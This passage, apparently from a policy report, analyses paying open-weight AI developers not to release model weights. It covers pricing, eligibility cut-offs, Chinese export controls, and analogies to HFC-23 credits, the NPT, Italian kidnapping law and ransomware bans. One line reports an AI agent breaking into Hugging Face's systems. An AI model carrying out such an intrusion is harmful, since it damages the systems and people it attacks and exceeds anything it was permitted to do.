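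Moonshot gains from publishing partly because it is short of computing power. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it could not keep up with demand. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the model for customers Moonshot can't serve. If Moonshot had more chips, it might prefer to keep those customers, so some of the value it gets from releasing weights probably comes from the chip shortage. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups learned from DeepSeek's success how much attention an open release attracts when they are looking for investors and staff.

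Releasing model weights may help Alibaba and Nvidia sell other products. People who build on Qwen may buy Alibaba's cloud services, and people who run any large model need chips, which Nvidia makes. Both companies would probably keep releasing weights if nobody paid them to stop. Z.ai and DeepSeek have released weights repeatedly, which suggests that they would too.

The answer is less clear for companies that sell closed models and publish others. OpenAI keeps its best models private but released the weights of two smaller ones, called gpt-oss, in 2025. Such companies routinely withhold models, so a payer could not tell from their record whether the next one would have stayed private anyway. By April 2026, several Chinese developers had also begun to withhold their newest weights because they could not afford to train expensive models and give them away, according to The Strategist's *Some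 Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to want weights released. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that open weights help make up for China's shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to design for. Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised equipment that Chinese telecoms companies once sold abroad. That equipment got the companies a foothold in countries that then depended on the rest of their systems. A government with these aims would want a high price for withholding weights.

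Most of today's open-weight developers therefore look like genuine releasers, which would publish without payment.

### Beijing's power to stop a release

Webster argues that the Chinese government can stop any Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. The government evidently did not think DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to publish. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster does not read this as a firm commitment to open weights, as some observers did, because the second of the "four views" in the same speech was about ensuring security and control. Chinese officials have long described development and security as equally important, and Webster thinks the government has not decided what to do when they conflict.

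Before the speech, China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. The options went as far as barring public release. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a version in which foreigners could no longer download the weights but could still use the models as a service.

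On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A new model might still need a licence, which officials could refuse. CNAS, introducing its later paper by Vivek Chilukuri, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, wrote that the draft signalled a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open models.

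These controls could make a restraint payment unnecessary. Cheung and Wang think China is moving towards three tiers, in which companies would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models for security review, and keep the most sensitive models inside the country. A foreign payer would most want to prevent the release of top-tier models, which Beijing would probably hold back for its own reasons. But Beijing and the payer might disagree about which models are dangerous. Chinese officials are partly worried about Western companies acquiring Chinese technology, and a model with little commercial value could still help someone plan a biological attack. CNAS also warns that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so a harmful model could be put in the wrong tier and released.

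A payer negotiating with Moonshot would also have to consider whether the company could carry out a threat to publish a model or keep a promise to withhold it. If the government can forbid a release, the threat is credible only if Moonshot could get permission. Moonshot may also be unable to accept payment to withhold the model if the government wants it published.

So far, people abroad have worried that China might stop publishing open models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that start-ups and research institutions around the world have come to depend on Chinese open models, and that Beijing is making clear it could cut them off. A government in that position could charge foreigners to keep releasing models, whereas a restraint payment would pay it not to release them.

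### The American argument

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington because it performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

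More than 200 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. They acknowledged the risks of releasing weights, but argued that open models help defenders find flaws and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. They asked the government for wider access to computing power and for shared training data, but did not offer to withhold any weights in return. A signatory would also find it awkward to demand money later for withholding weights, because it would have to argue that releasing its own model was dangerous.

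Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later that his company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it could take years. He wanted to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests would help a payer estimate the harm from a release before bargaining began. But if no law barred the model's holder from releasing it, a bad result would also give the holder official proof of how much its restraint was worth.

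The US government debated banning open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in August the White House settled on a voluntary arrangement for cooperation before release, which includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. American companies can therefore still lawfully publish weights, and one that asked to be paid not to would be offering to give up a lawful option.

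### Has anyone asked for something in return?

China has come closer to extortion in government talks than Moonshot did in announcing its models. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the first official American–Chinese dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign-policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer says the United States rejected a trade of "chips for safety" then and should reject it again.

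That was not extortion, since China was not threatening to publish anything. But such a trade would have the same weakness as lifting Iran's terrorism sanctions in return for nuclear limits, because the United States imposed its chip controls for reasons other than open weights. Other governments under chip controls might seek a similar trade.

China has since shown less interest in the trade. Chip controls were absent from the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, partly because Beijing felt less need for relief as its own chip industry grew, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises keeping both export controls and open-source policy out of the new talks, which would prevent either side from linking them. But The Wire China's *The AI Issue America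 and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) calls open-weight models an unusually promising subject for cooperation, and cites American reports that the misuse of open-source tools was on the summit's agenda. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders agreed in September to create such a channel. A state that wanted something in exchange for withholding weights could ask for it there.

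### What six months of delay is worth

Even a sincere holder can sell only the time until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Commey's paper gives a way to value that time.

Commey treats the wait for a substitute as random, with the same chance of one arriving in each moment. If substitutes arrive at a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. A substitute could be a rival's release, a stolen model or a distilled one. Commey adds up the time that dangerous users will have the capability, and discounts later time at a rate ρ, set at 0.35 a year for illustration.

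If the developer publishes today, the discounted total is 1/ρ. If it withholds, the total is λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)]. The share of the exposure that withholding avoids is therefore

ρ/(λ + ρ).

Suppose a rival's equivalent release is on average six months away, so λ is 2. If harm is proportional to exposure, withholding avoids 0.35/2.35, or about 15%, of the harm a release would do if no substitute ever appeared. In the running example that harm is 400 million dollars, so restraint is worth only about 60 million to the payer. The holder still gives up 40 million by not publishing, so the two can agree on a price between 40 and 60 million. Without the rival, the range would be 40 to 400 million.

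| Average wait for an equivalent release | Share of harm avoided | Most the payer should offer (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| No equivalent ever | 100% | 400 |
| 2 years | 41% | 165 |
| 1 year | 26% | 104 |
| 6 months | 15% | 60 |
| 3 months | 8% | 32 |
| Already public | 0% | 0 |

When the average wait is shorter than about 3.8 months, the most the payer should offer falls below 40 million dollars and no price suits both sides. Today's gap between open and closed models is close to 3.8 months. If a closed developer threatened to publish its best model, and open models would match it in 93 days anyway, a payer should offer no more than about 33 million dollars.

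The result is sensitive to the discount rate. Earlier calculations used a discount factor of 0.9, which corresponds to a rate of about 10.5% a year. At that lower rate, a six-month delay avoids only 5% of the harm and is worth $20 million, because the payer gives more weight to harm in later years, which the delay does not prevent. The higher rate makes sense if a model becomes less dangerous with time, for instance because software companies fix the flaws it can find.

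Commey also warns against using the gap in benchmark scores between open and closed models to estimate how long an attacker must wait for a capability. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so many people who can download it can't run it. An intelligence agency might steal a closed model long before an open one catches up. Withholding the open model would then delay ordinary users more than the agency.

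Those ordinary users include defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts many open models. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused to handle real attack code, so they ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines. If a payer had paid the developer not to release GLM 5.2, the staff would not have had this tool. If six months without a model costs defenders 20 million dollars in lost protection, the payer's limit in the example falls from 60 million to 40 million, which leaves nothing to bargain over.

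Delaying a release is worth more if defenders use the time to prepare. Commey considers giving selected defenders early access while everyone else waits. If they need 4.8 months on average to put their protections in place, and a substitute takes six months on average to appear, they finish first about 56% of the time. If the substitute takes only three months on average, that falls to 38%.

### Which conditions for extortion hold?

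Extortion over model weights requires a believable threat, a large harm, few substitutes and someone willing to pay. It will attract newcomers only if the models are cheap to build.

Moonshot and Z.ai could easily convince a payer that they will publish, since they do it regularly. As in Volpe's account of nuclear bargaining, they would find it harder to make a believable promise to stop. A closed American company would instead struggle to convince a payer that it would publish, because releasing its best model would undercut its own sales. Developers that used to publish everything but have begun to keep their newest models private because of cost deserve the most attention. Such a company could cite years of open releases when it asked for payment, even if it no longer meant to publish. China's final export rules could weaken threats from any Chinese developer by letting officials make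 the final decision on releases.

Open models already pose a real threat in cybersecurity. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. The models also cost little to run. Commey cites an estimate by the AI Security Institute that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But GLM 5.3 is already public, so a payer would be paying only to withhold what the next model adds, which at present is probably modest in most fields. That would change at once if a new model made biological weapons much easier to build.

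The main protection against extortion today is that substitutes are plentiful. On 1 September, according to Mozilla, the four highest-ranked models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. A developer that demanded money to keep one of those four open models private could offer only a short delay at best. But there may be fewer substitutes than this ranking suggests. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists releases by six companies among the key open models between January and August 2025. For the same months of 2026, it lists four models, three from Z.ai and one from Moonshot.

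Restrictions elsewhere would give the remaining publishers more bargaining power, even if they didn't improve their models or change their plans. Suppose that high costs and Chinese export rules led most open-weight developers to stop releasing weights, so that the average wait for an equivalent release rose from three months to two years. In the example, the most a payer should offer the last publisher would rise from $32 million to $165 million.

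No government has shown willingness to pay. The American framework offers companies little except official goodwill, and a source told Axios that China "doesn't care about that". A payment to a Chinese company would be hard to defend in Congress. Governments could quickly become willing to pay if officials learned that a particular model was about to make an attack on hospitals or water supplies much easier.

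Training a leading model from scratch is expensive, but distillation is cheaper. Amodei writes that it takes much less computing power and can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. A newcomer could therefore distil a closed model and threaten to publish the result, which might be more capable than anything the public could download. For now, it would have to find someone to pay quickly, before another developer published an equally good model for free.

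## Who should be eligible for payment, and how should the price be set?

A payer is in a better bargaining position if it decides who may receive money, how much, and in what form before anyone demands payment. If it waits, it has to bargain with someone whose model is already finished. Nobody appears to have tried such rules for model weights, but governments have spent decades adjusting similar ones for industrial gases and nuclear technology.

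### A cut-off date

The simplest rule is to pay only holders that qualified before a cutoff date, so a company can't earn a payment by building a model or taking up open release afterwards.

Governments adopted such a rule in December 2005 for HFC-23, a waste gas that factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22 could destroy to earn carbon credits. UNFCCC's *Implications of the implementation of project activities under the clean development mechanism* (2005) classed a factory as new unless it had run for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. Any output above the factory's best recent year in that period also counted as new. New production earned no credits, and because the period had already ended when the rule was adopted, owners could not change their production to qualify.

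A payer could similarly deal only with developers that had been publishing the weights of their best models for some time before the cutoff date. Speculators would start too late to qualify, and most bluffers would have no such record.

The cut-off date for eligibility has to fall before the payments are announced. In 2016 governments agreed to cut the use of HFCs, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate, and to help developing countries pay for converting their factories. UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which set the funding terms, put the cut-off at 1 January 2020 for most of those countries and 1 January 2024 for ten others, including India and Saudi Arabia. Companies therefore had more than three years, and in some countries more than seven, to build a factory that would qualify for payment.

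A payer may also abandon its cut-off date when it needs those it excluded. The fund that pays for these conversions once refused money to factories built after July 1995. UNEP reported that in 2007 governments agreed to phase out HCFC-22 and related gases faster, and told the fund to change its rule on the later factories. They probably could not have met the new timetable otherwise.

The NPT also has a cut-off date. Only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, count as nuclear-weapon states. India first tested one in 1974 and has never gained that status. But in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their restrictions on civil nuclear trade, so it got much of what the treaty offers countries that renounce nuclear weapons without giving up its own.

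The main drawback of a cut-off date is that excluded producers keep operating. UNFCCC's *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011) cites an estimate that the credit scheme covered about two-thirds of the refrigerant made in developing countries in 2006. By 2009 it covered less than half, with production lines outside the scheme making 288,000 of the 558,000 tonnes, according to *Approaches for AM0001* by the CDM Methodologies Panel, the scheme's technical advisers. Much of the waste gas from the newer factories went straight into the air.

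Each factory excluded from the payments released only its own gas, and the payments still got the other factories to hold back theirs. But a single excluded AI developer could make everyone else's restraint worthless by releasing its model weights.

### Paying developers, not models

A refrigerant factory can run for decades, but a leading AI model is out of date within months. If the cut-off date applied to models, the payer would soon have nothing left to buy. The date therefore has to apply to developers, which gives a fixed group of companies a claim to payment for models they have not yet trained. They could then try to increase the payment by training more models, or more dangerous ones.

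The HFC-23 scheme tried to prevent this with two caps. A factory could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to the level of its best recent year before 2005, and only on waste gas up to 3% of that output, or less if its own past rate had been lower. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* reports that, of 20 factories, twelve stopped production when they reached the output cap, six went over it and two stayed below. The cap evidently limited production aimed at earning credits, but some of the twelve might have produced less without credits.

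A payer could copy the caps by paying each developer a single yearly sum that covers all its models and any fine-tuned versions it makes. The developer would then earn nothing extra for a second dangerous model. But it might leave the scheme if it trained a model and had much more to gain by publishing it.

The panel also warned that owners had a strong incentive to keep old factories running past their normal lifetime, because a replacement would not qualify. A developer might likewise keep presenting itself as an open-weight company after it had lost interest in publishing weights.

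### A capability threshold

A payer also needs a way to turn away developers whose models would add little to the danger. One option is to count the floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Scholefield and colleagues found that the main thresholds in treaty proposals ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range.

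A computation threshold would help a payer by setting a minimum for the build cost, k. If a model qualifies only when its training used at least $60 million of computation, a newcomer can't get paid by finding a cheaper method. But the threshold would also exclude a small, cheaply fine-tuned model that was good at designing pathogens, and a speculator with enough money could meet it by wasting computation.

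The payer could instead test what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that such tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that can't answer hard questions about viruses probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but a model could answer them and still not be dangerous.

A developer hoping to be paid would want its model to look dangerous on these tests, whereas regulators usually worry that developers will make their models look safer than they are. A low score would therefore be convincing, because the developer wanted a high one, but a high score would be weaker evidence, since the developer might have trained the model for the test. So the payer should use tests only to reject applicants, and should never pay more for a higher score.

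Any threshold will need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest a review every couple of months. The payer could tie the threshold to the best model already public, to avoid paying for abilities that anyone can download.

### Payment by published rule

Even if the group of recipients is fixed, each can bargain for a higher payment. A payer can discourage this by publishing a rate and refusing to negotiate.

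The Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to give up ozone-depleting and climate-warming chemicals, works largely this way. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) lists its rates for a first 10% cut in HFCs. A country that uses less than 15 tonnes a year to service equipment gets $135,000, and one that uses between 300 and 360 tonnes gets $360,000. In return, the country must promise to reach the target without asking for more money.

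Published rates create odd incentives at the boundaries. A country with average use just below 200 tonnes gets $190,000, while one at 200 tonnes gets $325,000. A more serious problem for model weights is that the fund decides case by case what to pay countries that use more than 25,000 tonnes. The largest users can therefore still negotiate, while the published rates apply to recipients with little bargaining power. A payer for model weights might have only five or ten holders to deal with, all of them large.

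The payer could make its refusal to negotiate more believable by promising every holder the same price. Suppose five holders have equivalent models, and four have agreed to accept 45 million dollars each once the fifth joins. The fifth asks for 100 million. Without the promise, the payer would spend 280 million to avoid a loss of 400 million, so it would probably agree. With the promise, it would have to pay all five holders 100 million each, or 500 million, so it would refuse, and a holder that understood this would have no reason to ask for more.

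The promise could also prevent a good bargain. If the fifth holder really would gain 90 million dollars by publishing, paying only that holder the higher price would bring the total to 270 million. Under the promise, the payer would have to give all five holders 90 million each, or 450 million in total, and would do better to accept the release.

### The price window

A payer could base its price on the harm it avoids (V) or on the value the holder gives up by not releasing the weights (M). In the running example, V is $400 million and M is $40 million, so the first approach gives a price ten times as high.

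Governments have tried both methods on the same gas, HFC-23. Carbon credits were based on the warming the gas would have caused, so they paid factories many times the cost of destroying it. The UNFCCC listed issuing only enough credits to cover that cost as one remedy. Under the same principle, the Multilateral Fund can already pay a factory's cost of reducing its HFC-23 emissions. If a factory closes, the Fund can compensate it for lost profit, which is close to what M means for a developer.

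Paying for what the holder gives up has a further advantage, which comes from comparing M with the build cost. A holder accepts if the price, P, is at least M. A newcomer builds a model if qP + (1 − q)M is greater than k, where q is its chance of payment. If M is below k and P is no higher than k, that can't happen even when payment is certain. The payer can therefore buy restraint without attracting speculators at any price where

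M ≤ P ≤ k.

If a holder would gain 40 million dollars by publishing its model (M) and a newcomer would spend 60 million to build one (k), a payment between 40 and 60 million gives holders a reason not to publish without attracting newcomers. Five payments of 45 million cost 225 million. Each holder ends up 5 million better off than if it had published, and a newcomer would lose 15 million even if it were sure of payment. If each payment is 150 million, the five cost 750 million, and enough newcomers build models to bring the number of holders to 27.

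The lower price also lets the payer accept every genuine releaser instead of holding a lottery. If all five models have the same abilities, the payer stands to lose only 400 million in total, so it still makes sense to spend 225 million to prevent the releases, but not 750 million.

The next table shows how likely payment has to be before a newcomer builds, for three build costs.

| Price (million dollars) | Five payments (million dollars) | k = 60 million | k = 50 million | k = 42 million |
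|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 225 | Never builds | Never builds | 40% |
| 60 | 300 | Never builds | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 500 | 33% | 17% | 3% |
| 150 | 750 | 18% | 9% | 2% |

These percentages also show how much a payer depends on its cut-off date. Suppose newcomers are officially ineligible but suspect that the payer will relent, as the Multilateral Fund did over its 1995 rule. With k at 60 million dollars and a price of 150 million, they build if they think the chance of the payer relenting is above 18%. At a price of 45 million, they don't build even if they are sure it will relent.

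The window does not exclude a bluffing company that already has a powerful private model, because the company has already paid to build it. The payer still needs evidence that such a company would have released the weights.

### When the window closes

As training gets cheaper, k falls towards M and the window narrows. If k fell by half every year while M stayed at 40 million dollars, the window would close in about seven months. After that, newcomers could profit by building a model and publishing it, even if nobody offered payment. The payer would face a growing number of genuine releasers, and no price would deter newcomers from building more models.

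M might also fall, since there is less to gain from publishing a model when many others are as good. If M dropped to 20 million dollars and k to 30 million, the window would lie between those two figures, and a payer still offering 45 million would be well above it. A published price therefore needs a review date, because a payer that waits too long to cut it will attract the speculators it wanted to avoid.

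The payer can slow the narrowing by raising the eligibility threshold. The cost of matching a particular model falls quickly, but the cost of building one that surpasses every public model may not.

On the other hand, the risk of failure widens the range of safe prices. If only half of all attempts to build a model succeed, a newcomer spends an average of 120 million dollars per finished model, so any price up to 120 million is safe.

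### Measuring what the holder gives up

The lowest price in the window depends on M, which the payer can't observe directly. The payer can estimate a chemical factory's lost profit fairly well from its accounts, but a developer that publishes weights may gain mostly reputation and recruits, which don't appear in accounts.

Outsiders also have no instrument that could expose an exaggerated release value. With HFC-23, by contrast, scientists can compare the emissions governments report with the amount in the air. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimated emissions of 14,200 tonnes in 2023, and governments' reports accounted for less than 3,000 of them.

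If the payer posts a single price, holders have no reason to exaggerate what they would give up, because their claims can't raise it. But the price has to be high enough for the holder with the most to gain from publishing. Suppose four holders value release at $40 million and a fifth values it at $55 million. At a price of $45 million, the fifth could still publish, and if the models are alike, the other four payments would achieve nothing. The payer would have to offer all five about $56 million, or $280 million in total. If the fifth valued release at $90 million, no price in the window would be enough, and the payer would have to pay more than k and rely on its cut-off date to keep newcomers out.

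The alternative is to estimate each holder's M from its past releases, using only figures from before the cut-off date. The estimate depends on the formula. If a developer gained 20, 30 and 70 million dollars from its last three releases, using the average gives 40 million, but using the highest gives 70 million, which is above the build cost.

The HFC-23 scheme's advisers proposed a similar correction in 2011, replacing each factory's best year with its average. They also wanted to cut the cap on waste gas from 3% to either 1% or 1.4%. CDM Watch (2011), a campaign group, welcomed the changes but wanted a cap of 0.2%. It argued that the factories had already recovered the cost of their equipment and could now destroy gas equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide for less than 10 cents.

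By the same argument, if a developer has found paying customers for its private model and so has less to gain from publishing it, the payer should offer less when it renews the contract. A developer that expected this would have less reason to look for customers, as in Harstad's model.

Payments for forests have the same difficulty. The payer compares a country's deforestation with a reference level, an estimate of what would have happened without payment, usually based on past clearing. Brazil's Amazon Fund uses a ten-year average and recalculates it every five years, so protecting the forest well now lowers the reference level and can reduce later payments. A fixed level would avoid this but become less accurate every year.

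### Benefits that only a cooperating holder can use

Money attracts speculators partly because anyone can use it. The payer could instead offer access to another company's best closed models and a place in a joint research project. An established developer might value this offer at $45 million because it has products to improve and staff to send. A newcomer that would build a model only to get paid might value it at $10 million, so it would rather publish the model and take $40 million. Since that would not cover the $60 million cost of building the model, the newcomer would not build it.

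Several treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed include such a benefit. Only a joint international laboratory could train models above a certain level of computation or risk. A place in that laboratory would be valuable to a developer that could no longer train such models alone, but of little use to someone who only wanted cash. North Korea's light-water reactors followed a similar principle, since the country could run them only with foreign help.

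The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available from UNODA, promises all its members cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. A country qualifies by joining, and coming close to building a bomb first does not entitle it to more.

But the same technology can bring a country closer to a bomb, and Iran has long cited this part of the treaty to defend its right to enrich uranium. Giving a developer access to closed AI models carries a similar risk, because the developer could distil them. Help with security or safety testing would be less risky, but developers would probably value it less. Moonshot might want computing power most, but providing that would be even riskier.

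Benefits in kind can also cost the payer more than they are worth to the recipient. If the payer spends $70 million on a package that the recipient values at $45 million, the extra $25 million goes toward keeping speculators away. That expense is justified if cash would attract many speculators, but not if a cut-off date already excludes them.

Instalments limit repeat demands only if the payer fixes the total and the dates at the start. The Multilateral Fund makes countries report on how they used one payment when they request the next. If the amount is open to negotiation each time, the holder can make a new demand at every due date. Equal instalments also deter release less towards the end, because less money is still owed. If the payer spreads 45 million dollars over nine payments of 5 million, only 35 million remains after the second. A holder that could still gain 40 million by publishing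 would then do better to publish or ask for more. The schedule works only if the gain from publishing falls at least as fast as the money still owed.

### Latecomers and those who never built a model

A cut-off date favours older companies. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, its first leading open model, in July 2025. A rule that required three years of such releases by December 2026 would exclude Moonshot, although it now has the strongest open-weight model. A new developer that sincerely believed in openness would get nothing for withholding its weights, while an older rival would receive $45 million that it could spend competing with the new developer.

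One reply to the complaint of unfairness is that excluding latecomers from payment takes nothing from them, since they remain free to release their weights. This answers the complaint better than it helps the payer, who still suffers the harm if they do.

Another option is to let newcomers qualify after a waiting period. Some governments suggested letting new refrigerant factories earn credits after three years of operation. A similar rule would work badly for model weights if developers had to build up a record of open releases while they waited, because the scheme would encourage the releases it was meant to prevent.

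Small exceptions can also create bad incentives. In 2011 the HFC-23 scheme's advisers considered allowing factories more credits if they also destroyed gas from production lines outside the scheme. They realised that a factory with no such line might build one to qualify, so they proposed limiting the extra credits to factories that already had one.

Setting the price inside the window is a better answer. At 45 million dollars, nobody can profit by building a model just to be paid, so the payer can accept latecomers that built a model for their own reasons and can show that they would otherwise release the weights. The payer needs to exclude these latecomers only if it pays more than k.

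Others may object that the payer rewards only those who can do harm. A laboratory that decided never to build a dangerous model gets nothing, and so does a country that never had the means. Setting the price close to M weakens this objection, because a holder paid 45 million dollars is only 5 million better off than if it had published. At 150 million, the holder would be 110 million better off, and the laboratory that decided not to build a model would have good reason to regret that decision.

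Forest payments raised the same objection. Guyana had cleared very little of its forest, so a reference level based on its own past clearing would have earned it almost nothing for keeping the rest. In 2009 Norway promised Guyana up to 250 million dollars, and the two governments agreed on a reference level that also reflected the much higher clearing rates of other developing countries. This was fairer to Guyana, but Norway was partly paying to prevent clearing that would probably never have happened.

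Rewarding laboratories that don't have a dangerous model can also discourage them from building one. Suppose a laboratory receives benefits worth 10 million dollars and would lose them all if it built such a model. Building would then be worthwhile only if the restraint payment exceeded 70 million dollars, instead of 60 million. Providing these benefits in cash to 30 laboratories would cost 300 million dollars, more than the five restraint payments put together. Offering access to models or membership of a joint project would be cheaper, because each additional laboratory adds little to the cost.

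## What should a payer do when someone threatens to release?

Suppose a holder announces that it will publish its weights in 30 days unless it gets $150 million. A year earlier, the payer's best plan was to refuse all such demands, so that nobody would bother to make them. Now the model exists, and refusing could cost the payer $400 million. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when it has to be carried out. A payer with many cases ahead may refuse in order to protect its reputation. Any other payer has to arrange in advance that it can't pay, or that it would lose by paying.

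### Tying the payer's hands

The most direct device is a law, which could forbid officials to pay more than a published rate, or to pay anyone who had not qualified before the demand. It need not ban every restraint payment, since that would also rule out honest bargains. But a legislature can repeal its own law. If repeal takes three months, the law defeats a 30-day deadline, but a patient holder can set a longer one.

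The payer could also leave the response to an agency that can pay the published rate but has no authority to bargain. Schelling observed that a negotiator gains strength by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change. But a holder with a dangerous model will try to bypass the agency and appeal to a minister.

Several governments could instead pool their money in one fund and promise not to make side deals. To make the promise believable, each could leave a deposit that it would lose by paying separately. A government facing the demand for 150 million dollars saves 250 million by giving in, so a deposit of 300 million would make refusal cheaper. Deposits would not work against the worst threats, however. If the release would do 4 billion dollars of harm, the deposit would have to exceed 3.85 billion, and few governments would hand over that much.

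### Italy's frozen bank accounts

Italy tried to stop ransom payments after criminal gangs had kidnapped hundreds of people over two decades. Magistrates could already freeze the assets of a victim's family, but a March 1991 law required them to do so in every case and restricted kidnap insurance.

Kidnapping almost disappeared, but the law came too late to explain most of the fall. *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) counts an average of 46 kidnappings a year between 1974 and 1984 and about ten a year between 1985 and 1994. It attributes the fall partly to the law, and also to policing, political pressure and the profits of the drugs trade.

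Some families got around the freeze by not reporting the kidnapping, and others by having friends raise the money, according to a first-hand account cited in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012). Giuseppe Soffiantini's kidnappers held him for 237 days and cut off part of each ear. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reports that they collected five billion lire, half of what they had demanded, despite the law.

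The law may also have changed how kidnappers worked. Detotto and colleagues studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. After 1991 the cases split into "express" kidnappings that ended within days, before the authorities could act, and long ones that lasted about 200 days on average. The express kidnappings make sense, since a freeze matters less to a kidnapper who wants only what the victim can withdraw from a cash machine. But the evidence for this pattern is weak, because only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law and the estimated effect on express kidnappings is very close to zero.

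Nobody knows how many kidnappings went unreported. Barbieri and Mete believe that families reported almost all of them, whereas Detotto and colleagues warn that their data may miss some of the shortest. Both could be right, because a family can hide a kidnapping that ends the same day more easily than one that lasts for months. If victims hid more cases after 1991, the official figures make the law look more effective than it was.

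Paying also carried the risk of further demands. The family of Cesare Casella, who was kidnapped in 1988, paid one billion lire, and the kidnappers told them to treat it as a first instalment. Later demands reached five billion. Casella escaped after two years.

### Ransomware and the British ban

American sanctions forbid payments to particular recipients. In 2020 the Treasury warned companies that paying a ransom to a sanctioned hacker could bring a penalty even if the victim didn't know who the hacker was. It offered leniency to victims who reported the attack promptly. The United States had sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in December 2019. The group kept renaming its malicious software, and by 2022 security researchers had linked it to attacks using LockBit, a tool that many other criminals rented. A victim who saw only the LockBit name could not tell whether payment was legal.

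A thief with a copied model, or a company willing to negotiate through an unknown intermediary, could hide their identity more easily than a well-known developer could.

Britain plans to go further and ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. The government announced the plan on 3 December 2026, but the ban is not yet law. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the aim is to make attacks on these targets unprofitable. The government also acknowledges that significant cases may go unreported each year.

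Under the UK's ransomware plan, medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days. The plan is weaker than earlier versions. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials once wanted every victim to report and to get a licence before paying. Victims outside the ban would now disclose a payment only after making it, too late for anyone to stop it. Such a payment may still break sanctions law, but the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

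The government will privately tell infrastructure companies that the ban covers them, but will not publish a full list. Martin asked how this would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and got no answer. Many attackers pick their victims opportunistically anyway. *Will you have to report paying a ransom*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, also raises the risk that attackers will turn to private companies that can still pay.

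A ban on restraint payments would avoid the first difficulty, because a few governments could announce it to a few dozen developers. The second would remain, because if one government bound itself not to pay, someone holding the weights could make the same demand of an ally, a large company or a philanthropist who feared the release. The ban would need to cover private payers at home, and a treaty or pooled fund would have to cover allied governments.

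### Disqualifying anyone who threatens

A payer can also make anyone who threatens a release ineligible for payment. The rule would apply to a holder that names its own price and says it will publish unless it is paid that amount. Honest holders must still be free to announce their plans and apply for the published rate. Others would soon learn to get around the rule by hinting at a threat instead of stating it.

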